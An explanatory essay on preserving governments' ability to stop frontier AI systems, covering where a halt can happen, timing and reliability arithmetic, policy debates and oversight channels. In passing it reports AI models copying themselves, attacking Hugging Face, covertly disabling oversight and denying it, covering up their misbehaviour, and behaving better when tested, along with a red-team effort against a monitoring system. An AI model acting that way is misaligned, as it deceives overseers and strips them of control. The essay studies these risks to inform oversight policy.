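# Keeping the Human Ability to Intervene in AI Industries

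## What it takes for a society to be able to intervene

A right to intervene in artificial intelligence (AI) is a public authority's lawful power to correct, restrict or halt an AI system or its developer, together with the practical ability to use that power. It is not an established legal term. Governments hold comparable powers over other hazardous industries. For example, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two fatal crashes. Few AI laws contain similar powers, although a small number of companies build the most capable systems, which now carry out long tasks with little supervision.

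The ability to intervene has a legal half and a practical half, and either can easily exist without the other. A ministry may have a statute that lets it suspend a dangerous model but no way to find out which data centres run it, while a cloud company may be able to cut off the same model within minutes but have no legal duty to do so. The practical half, intervention capacity, is the ability to see a problem, judge it, order a remedy, carry it out and bear the cost.

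*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) provides some evidence on how often the legal authority or the technology to stop an AI system is missing. It used language models from two rival companies to independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of those nothing stopped the system. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing.

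Much of the large legal share comes from one coding rule, which counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The balance reverses for systems that act on their own over several steps, where 30 of 35 gaps were technical. Only six of those 30 involved software agents (most of the rest were vehicles and robots), so the database contains little evidence about the most advanced AI. The 340 unused stops are perhaps more telling, since they suggest that people do not always intervene even when they have both the power and the means.

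### How a frontier model is built, stored and served

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it by using a large cluster of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference.

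Training an AI model takes far more hardware than running it. A frontier training run uses 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The scale of a training run makes it conspicuous. A finished model is easy to copy, because the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training also leaves copies in many places, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save intermediate versions, and there is not yet a way to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone. Many proposals therefore rely on compute monitoring, which means tracking AI chips and checking what work they do.

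Developers can host a model themselves or release its weights. Users reach a hosted model over the internet while the weights stay on machines that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it privately, after which no single party can recall it.

### What an authority can stop, and who holds the switch

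An intervention can target anything from a single customer's account to the world's supply of AI chips. A broader intervention catches more harmful activity but also disrupts more people who have done nothing wrong.

| Target | What the intervention does | Who can carry it out | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use | Suspends an account, an agent or a pattern of use | The organisation operating the system, or the developer | The model, for everyone else |
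| A hosted model | Limits or ends inference | The developer or its cloud provider | Actions already under way, and any copies elsewhere |
| A training run | Pauses or ends the building of a model | The developer, or the data centre it rents | Earlier models and saved versions |
| A company | Bars an activity or attaches conditions to it | The company itself, under an order from a regulator or court | Rival developers |
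| A supply of chips | Withholds, tracks or limits hardware | Chip makers, exporting states or a group of states | Chips already delivered |

For each target, a society can match its response to the danger, from requiring a fix to ordering a full shutdown. A regulator worried about cyberattacks, for instance, might require a developer to block certain requests without restricting the rest of the service.

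Public authorities directly control very little of this machinery. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an AI agent, meaning a model joined to a program that lets it use tools: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. Developers, customers, cloud companies, chip makers and utilities each control some of these, but nobody controls them all. A stop order is an official order to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down a model or a training run. It therefore usually requires a private firm to use controls it owns, as when Anthropic took two models offline after a US government order in June 2026.

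Control over AI is also divided between countries. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion column, points out that a country can be formally sovereign and still unable to act if critical digital infrastructure is located elsewhere. A court in such a country could rule against a foreign developer but have no access to its servers. Barnett argues that lasting restraint on AI development would take a group of states, because each would want proof that its rivals were complying too.

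### Supervising one decision is a smaller task

Much of the writing on human control of AI concerns a person who watches over a system while it does a particular job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Its simplest example is a radiologist who corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. Designers who watch for declining performance over many cases, and compliance officers who can demand retraining, oversee the same task on longer timescales.

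Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a driver who sees small children approaching, pauses the car's automatic parking until they have passed, and then lets the car finish. Herrmann distinguishes this kind of temporary correction from an emergency shutdown because the automated process is meant to resume.

A public authority's decision affects people who had no part in the task. Millions may lose a service, the developer has legal rights to defend, and the officials usually know the system only from outside. Even an excellent supervisor in every hospital couldn't stop a model that is assisting a cyberattack from someone else's account. But Gaube and colleagues set a condition for individual oversight that also applies to public authorities. Whoever intervenes must understand when to act and have enough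 control over the system to change what happens.

### Six requirements

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest testing a government against an imagined event and asking who would do what if it happened today. In one of their examples an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. That would be a loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can readily correct it. A government facing it would need six things:

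- Information. Someone has to notice the copying, tell the government, and find out which cloud companies are involved.
- Judgement. Officials must be able to tell a serious escape from a harmless software fault, and to choose a remedy that fits.
- Authority. The law must name who may give the order, to whom, and on what trigger, the event or finding that legally permits it.
- Technical means. The cloud companies must be able to pick out the right machines and shut them down before the model moves again.
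- Tolerable cost. If hospitals or banks share those machines, or depend on the same model, officials may hold back from an order that they have every right to give.
- Checks on the power. An official who can switch off a widely used model can also punish a critic or favour a competitor. One danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry, or one company in it, instead of the public.

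Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper from October 2026, divide intervention capacity differently. They write it as a function of six factors:

$$C_{\text{int}} = f(L, O, A, I, D, B)$$

Here $L$ is the ability to locate the dangerous process, $O$ is how observable its behaviour is, $A$ is effective authority, $I$ is the ability to isolate or interrupt the relevant parts, $D$ is the degree to which important functions depend on the system, and $B$ is the availability of an independent fallback. The function has no specified form and its factors have no units, so it can be used as a checklist but not to calculate a score.

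The checklist improves on the single word "information" by separating locating a process from observing its behaviour. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion but could not locate the process behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test agents four days later, according to Perez. The checklist also separates dependence, which makes a shutdown harder to bear, from having a fallback, which makes it easier provided that the fallback is not another copy of the system that has to stop.

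Two of the six requirements, judgement and checks on the power to intervene, are harder to find in the formula. Judgement appears elsewhere in the paper, in a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. Checks on the power are not among the formula's factors, which makes sense because the paper is about how catastrophes get past safeguards and so focuses on failures to stop them. A society also has to worry about wrongful orders to stop, so Perez treats the right to contest an order and liability for a mistaken one as parts of the same design.

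### The timing condition

All of this has to happen fast enough. If the clock starts when the dangerous activity begins, an intervention prevents irreversible harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{execute}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

that is, if the time to notice the problem, the time to judge it and give an order, and the time to carry the order out add up to less than the time until harm that no later action can undo.

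Because the three times add up, being fast in one may not make up for being slow in another. Perez gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The danger was in plain view and the button would have worked immediately, so nearly all of the delay was in deciding to act.

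Governments can decide faster whether to intervene if they agree in advance on what will trigger intervention. Sienicki and Sienicki add that automatic limits can act on warning signs before anyone understands the cause, although such limits will presumably also halt some harmless activity. Developers can allow more time for intervention, for example by restricting what a model may do so that harm spreads more slowly. For a dangerous open-weight model, that time effectively runs out at publication because nobody can recall the downloads, so the entire intervention has to happen before release.

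Over longer periods, safeguards can fall behind changes to AI systems. This happens when a developer upgrades a system more often than institutions can assess it and respond. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this lag does not necessarily mean the safeguards have failed, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, and a developer can hold back an upgrade until the response is ready.

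The term on the right is the most awkward because nobody knows its value beforehand. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return. No one can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it. An authority could therefore miss the deadline without knowing when it was. Barnett proposes protecting optionality, the ability to choose a policy later without adopting it now, by acting before the signals are clear.

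### The arithmetic of a chain

Five of the requirements behave like links in a chain. Information, judgement, authority, technical means and tolerable cost must all hold for a stop to happen, while the checks bear on whether it should. Suppose that each link holds in 80% of emergencies and that the links are independent, so that the failure of one says nothing about the others. The whole chain then holds with probability

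$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A country that looked fairly well prepared on every count would fail in two emergencies out of three. Perfecting a single link would raise the figure only to 41%. To get the whole chain to 80%, every link would have to hold about 96% of the time. (The 80% is an illustration and not an estimate of any real government's readiness.)

Real links are unlikely to be independent, so the chance that the whole chain holds depends on how their failures overlap. If each of the five links still holds 80% of the time, the chain could hold as often as 80% of the time, if all five always fail together, or never, if each fails in a different fifth of emergencies. Shared causes tend to raise the chance that the chain holds. For instance, one competent agency may supply both the information and the judgement, so that the two succeed or fail together.

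A higher average success rate can still hide emergencies in which intervention almost always fails. Suppose three quarters of emergencies are easy, with each link holding 95% of the time, and one quarter are hard, with each link holding 35% of the time. Every link still averages 80%, and the chain now holds 58% of the time overall, but only about 0.5% of the time in hard emergencies. A model that worked against its own shutdown would probably create a hard emergency, because it could spoil the evidence, mislead the people deciding and obstruct the order all at once. Perez cites experiments in which models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it.

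Backups, of which only one has to work, are less reliable as a group when they can fail for the same reason. Two independent shutdown routes that each work 80% of the time give a 96% chance that at least one does. If both rely on the same network and always fail together, the chance drops to 80%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protective arrangements that look separate may share communications, infrastructure or sources of information, so knowing how many there are is less useful than knowing what they depend on.

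The number of capabilities a real response would need is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 government capabilities, such as containing a model or mobilising institutions, and rated 13 of them against a set of crisis scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, whereas biological scenarios needed few. These counts are only suggestive, because the team did the ratings itself and assessed each capability at most twice. But if a response needed 12 capabilities and each independently had an 80% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 7% of the time. The team also judged that, in the vast majority of cases, a government could not field the capability within the scenario's timescale unless it had prepared beforehand.

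## Whether to prepare the power before it is needed

If Mengesha and colleagues are right, governments that wait for an emergency before they build their capabilities will usually be too late. But preparing takes money and attention, it may slow an industry that benefits many people, and a government that can switch off an AI system can do so for bad reasons. Whether preparing is worthwhile depends on how likely the emergency is and how well a government would use the power. People who have thought hard about AI disagree widely on both.

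### Early ignorance and late entrenchment

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. As an example of early ignorance, Collingridge cites a British royal commission on the motor car, which in the 1900s thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

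A similar example in AI law is SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor later vetoed. It covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that this threshold would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

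Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and recommended favouring decisions that are cheap to correct. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had already shown why that might be worth paying for, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their case was a piece of wild land that its owner could develop now or leave alone. Nobody can undo the development, but an owner who waits can still develop later. If the owner expects to learn more in the meantime, waiting has an extra value, because it leaves the owner free to act on what they learn. In simplified form, and applied to AI, that value is

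$$E[\max(R, C)] - \max(E[R], E[C])$$

where $R$ is the payoff from restricting the technology, $C$ is the payoff from carrying on, and $E$ means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is the result of choosing after learning the truth, and the right-hand term is the result of choosing now.

Suppose that carrying on has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100, while restricting always brings 0. Carrying on is worth −1 on average, so someone who had to choose today would restrict and get 0. Someone who could wait to learn which case was true before choosing would get 9 on average. This advantage disappears if they learn which case is true only after the harm is done, or if nothing they learn would change the decision.

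It also isn't automatically an argument for restriction, because restricting can be irreversible too. Winter and Bullock note that regulatory regimes are hard to change once a government has committed to one. Delay can also cost lives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions a father who died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and the essay is a call to slow down.)

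### Relying on markets and existing law

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation". The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* argues that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) contrasts an American habit of trying first with a European habit of regulating first, which he blames for Europe's weak technology industry. In testimony to another congressional committee, he listed laws that already apply to AI, including product recall powers, product defect law, civil rights law and consumer protection.

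The record of early regulation gives this view some support. Winter and Bullock disagree with the view, but they accept that the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight than its 1992 attempt to regulate home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

Thierer also objects to the government requiring a switch. In an interview for Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that companies would meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. Thierer also argued that the requirement could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not bind Chinese ones. Thierer thinks this happened with commercial drones, when the United States required years of approvals and China did not. Thierer's final objection is that a government switch over a communications technology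 would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

The weakness of relying on existing law is that much of it takes effect only after harm occurs. A court can make a developer compensate the victims of a cyberattack, but this helps little if the harm is irreversible or exceeds what the developer could pay. Winter and Bullock also compare AI with nuclear weapons, which nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. They argue that if AI becomes comparably important to armies, governments will regulate it whatever their principles, and will do so badly if they are unprepared. Existing law can also give officials plenty of power and little guidance. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein makes this criticism of the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

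Thierer's position is less absolute than the slogan suggests. In his 2025 testimony, he was open to Congress giving more authority and money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and considering new transparency or liability rules. He thus accepts much of the case for learning about AI systems in advance. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether officials should also have a standing power to stop those systems.

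### Restricting before anyone has proved harm

The precautionary principle tells governments to act against a serious possible harm before they have proof of it. Its strictest version forbids any risky activity until those who want to do it prove it safe. For AI, that could mean a ban on some kinds of research, or a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill of this kind in September 2026, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. It would permanently ban companies from developing "superintelligence", which the bill's summary defines broadly enough to include systems that only match human cognitive performance.

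The best argument for precaution is that trial and error works only if the errors are survivable. Some scholars go further and treat human extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Precaution also puts the burden of proof on developers, who know more about their systems than anyone else.

Winter and Bullock reply that a ban in democracies might not make catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. They add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. This is a strong objection to the argument from infinity, because when the stakes are infinite on both sides, the calculation can't settle which is better. It is a weaker objection to ordinary caution. They fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run, but the average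 past technology may be a poor guide to one they think could rival the industrial revolution.

The European Union endorses a milder form of precaution, which weighs the cost of regulating against the cost of failing to regulate. Winter and Bullock say it may be compatible with their own proposal.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Their proposal, "radical optionality", is that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the institutions, information and flexible legal authority to regulate well later. The published essay makes four assumptions:

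- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to govern it will take years, so governments can't wait until it exists.

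A web preview of Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance. The case for preparing doesn't depend on this assumption, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good can accept the other four and has, if anything, more reason to prepare.

Most of the measures they recommend are ways to gather information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information privately to a government office, and auditors would check both. Whistleblowers would have legal protection when they report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. Governments would test models, hire more experts, share information with allies and help companies protect their weights from theft. Legislatures would let an agency update definitions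 such as "frontier model", to avoid repeating the problem with SB 1047. They could also pass rules that take effect only if a stated event occurs.

The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on these measures, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost many times over. But that reasoning would justify almost any programme with a small chance of helping, and officials who can only run a few at once need some way to choose among them.

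A bigger difficulty is that Winter and Bullock deliberately left a large expansion of emergency powers off their list, because they take the danger of abuse seriously. A government that followed their advice might therefore understand a dangerous model very well and still lack the authority to stop it. It could ask the legislature for that authority then, but Winter and Bullock themselves stress how hard it is to pass federal laws in the United States, where Congress enacted only 27 in 2023. They use that figure to argue against barring states from regulating AI before a federal system exists, but it is an equally good reason not to wait until late to create the power to stop a model.

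Even the modest version might be open to abuse. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all the recommendations but doubts that the new authorities would be as harmless as Winter and Bullock suggest, since a motivated government can find a far more forceful use for a power than its drafters imagined. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which these rules would cover.)

### Building an off switch in order to use it

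The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, also wants governments to prepare, but expects that they will have to use what they build. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, describe four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

- Off switch and halt. Countries together build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and at some point use them for a long global halt.
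- US national project. The US government races to build superintelligent systems before anyone else, and to control AI development worldwide.
- Light touch. Governments leave most decisions to AI companies, much as they did when the agenda appeared.
- Threat of sabotage. Rival countries keep one another's AI projects small by threatening to attack them.

They then rate the level of four dangers in each scenario. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

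| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse of AI | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of two people, Barnett and Scher, and depend heavily on their belief that the default result of current AI development is human extinction. They think developers are on course to build systems far more capable than humans without being able to understand or control them. Anyone who accepts that will favour the halt, the only scenario with a low rating for loss of control. Someone who thinks developers will probably learn to control such systems would find the halt much less attractive, because it delays the benefits of AI and could last for decades. Barnett and Scher acknowledge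 the delay, and add that a halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy.

The agenda argues that even people who disagree about a halt should agree that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda adds that the infrastructure for a halt could take years to build and that there may be no disaster beforehand to prompt a decision, so work should begin before countries agree that they need a halt.

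Thierer's objections show that the switch is still controversial. Once a government can stop a technology, it can more easily do so by mistake or for political advantage, so a person can consistently oppose having a switch at all. The international version would also require much more than Winter and Bullock propose, including close monitoring of advanced chips and limits on publishing some research. Winter and Bullock say that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, and that people who want one should support more modest preparations in the meantime.

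### What the option is worth

A small calculation can show which of these disagreements matter most. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that society will need to restrain AI, that failing to do so would cause harm of 100, and that a prepared power would work half the time. Preparation costs 1, and misuse of the power would cost 40. The value of preparing is then

$$V = (0.10 \times 0.5 \times 100) - 1 - 40m = 4 - 40m$$

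where $m$ is the chance of misuse. At a 5% chance of misuse the option is worth +2, and at 15% it is worth −2. It breaks even at 10%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Value at 5% misuse | Value at 15% misuse | Break-even chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | 10% |
| Need for restraint is 2% likely | −2 | −6 | 0% |
| Need for restraint is 20% likely | +7 | +3 | 22.5% |
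| Power works 90% of the time | +6 | +2 | 20% |
| Existing law would already work 20% of the time | 0 | −4 | 5% |
| Preparation costs 3 | 0 | −4 | 5% |
| Harm is 1,000 | +47 | +43 | None |

Much of the disagreement between Thierer and MIRI fits in this table. Someone who thinks that restraint is very unlikely to be necessary, or that existing law would mostly cope, should refuse even a fairly safe power. Someone who expects extinction without it should accept the power even if misuse is certain, because it would still be worth +9. (This assumes that the worst misuse costs only 40. A permanent dictatorship would cost far more, which is presumably why MIRI worries about lock-in as well.)

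Evidence seems unlikely to settle the chance that restraint will be needed. One Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, puts the probability that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. The columnist in The Indian Express replies that there is no empirical method for calculating such a number, but still favours keeping the capacity to intervene. But the design of the power can change the chance of misuse. A law that cut that chance from 15% to 5% would add 4 to the value of the option, four times the cost of preparation. Raising the power's reliability from 50% to 90% would add the same amount.

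The example leaves out several things. An unprepared government can misuse the laws it already has, so only the misuse that preparation adds should count against it. A power may also work least often in the worst emergencies, in which case an average of 50% is too high. And the example treats preparation as a single decision, although a government could first build up its knowledge of AI, which is less open to misuse, before deciding on a power to stop anything.

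### What preparation costs the industry

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place negligible burdens on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This seems right for reporting. They estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea when the department consulted them, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details and emphasised secure handling of the information. Whistleblower protection also places little burden on companies, apart from some frivolous lawsuits.

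The claim is weaker for closer supervision. Winter and Bullock themselves say that audits are less light-touch than reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that "safety cases and monitoring have significant costs", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Altman was defending a slower pace and thought the costs were well worth it, so he was not raising them to avoid rules. Smaller companies may find the costs harder to bear, and Thierer argues that heavy paperwork favours firms with the resources to complete it.

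The claim also leaves out the expense of a working shutdown capability. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of powerful systems to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow or shut them down, and would fine violators up to $2 million a day. Winter and Bullock's list contains nothing comparable. "Almost nothing" therefore fairly describes the cost of telling the government more, but it is untested as a description of what the full ability to intervene would cost. In the worked example, though, an option with a 5% chance of misuse would keep some value until the cost of preparation tripled, so higher costs alone would not defeat the case for preparing unless they were much higher.

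### The September 2026 argument over pace

In June 2026 *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Its concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) observed that a pause would be convenient for Anthropic, because its billions in revenue would continue while its competitors stopped advancing.

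In an essay on 12 September, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down now, because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He proposed that outside evaluators have the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support. Musk later said, however, that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

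President Trump rejected the idea within two days. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he told reporters in Ireland "Whoever wins AI, wins," and argued that the United States had to keep its lead over China. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax". He was refusing to slow down, which is different from refusing to prepare. He also said some guardrails might make sense, according to the Czech site Newstream's *Tech boys narazili u Trumpa*, which cites the Financial Times.

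David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, made the sharper objection that companies frightened by their unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, and that their exposure to lawsuits already gives them a selfish reason to do so. He also suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, with rules that would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. That suspicion is reasonable, and it is a good reason for people outside those companies to write the rules. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei said that voluntary action by a single firm would not be enough.

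In November Amodei published a second essay with principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three would fit easily within radical optionality, since they mainly give outsiders better information. The speed limit and the pacing are restraints, and a government would need to decide that it was time to impose them.

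Congress was divided over how quickly to act. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted immediate action, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* also reports that public opposition to new AI data centres had become an issue for candidates of both parties before the November elections. That opposition may make politicians more willing to confront AI companies, but people who object to a data centre near their home may not want officials to have the power to shut down a model.

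## Knowing enough about the developers to act

An authority must know that a model exists before it can stop it. In November 2026 outsiders learned that Anthropic had finished training three models since July that it had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that staff who used the most capable one thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be inflated. Still, an order that covered only the models on sale would have missed the ones that Anthropic's researchers valued most.

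The information came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. Anthropic had invited METR to study its internal data. An authority needs to know which models exist, what each one can do, what has already gone wrong with it, and where it runs. No single channel supplies all of this, and most provide little information about where a model runs, which is easier to learn by tracking chips.

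### What companies report about themselves

The easiest way to get information about developers is to require written disclosures, either to the public or to a government office. According to Winter and Bullock, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require frontier developers to publish their safety policies, which the large companies were already doing voluntarily. The European Union's Code of Practice asks for more detail, including a report on how each model complies with the developer's safety framework, but developers do not always have to send these documents to the regulator, the European AI Office.

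A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have given the US government more information about developers, covering the results of their internal safety tests and the measures protecting model weights. Its title, as given in METR's *Updates*, also mentions computing clusters, so the rule might have helped show where models run. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

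A company that writes its own report also chooses what the public reads. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

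The difference could matter a lot if a law used such a number as a trigger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An official with only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. Outside review can also catch weak reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with flaws in its sample size and wording.

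Incident reports describe how systems fail in practice, which a description of their abilities cannot do. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The requirement therefore depends on developers noticing incidents. In October 2026 one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, finished a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to spot misbehaving models. They found several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found some. METR also warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, in which case a developer could comply fully with a reporting law and still report nothing.

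Developers may also leave out incidents that they know about. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that number is even roughly right, the incidents that make the news are a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

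Even a known incident can be hard to understand. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One researcher later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

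### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell the government what their company has left out. California already protects workers who report that their employer has broken the law. SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic risk, but only by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. An engineer on another team who reported a danger might therefore have no protection unless the company had also broken the law. Winter and Bullock point out that a company might create such a danger legally. For example, a company that released a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, without warning, would probably have done nothing illegal.

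The EU's whistleblower rules have the same gap. From August 2026 they cover breaches of the AI Act, but they generally do not cover dangers that don't involve a breach of EU law. In the United States, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would close the gap there by protecting anyone who tells the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety.

Legal protection may not be enough to get people to speak up. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the firings could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders, whether or not they were justified. A regulator also can't count on having a whistleblower, since that requires someone who happens to know about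 a danger and is willing to risk a career to report it.

### Testing before release

A government that runs its own tests no longer has to take a developer's word for what a model can do. CAISI, the US testing body, had carried out more than 40 evaluations by July 2026, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). It also had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Martijn Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, argues that routine tests would also help in an emergency. Officials could check an alarming claim about a model within 72 hours, but only because they would already have earlier results to compare it with.

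Testing a finished model just before release misses a good deal. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026):

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release.
- The danger can depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.
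- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its main example is persuasive. The Hugging Face attack came from a system at a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

### Evaluators inside the company

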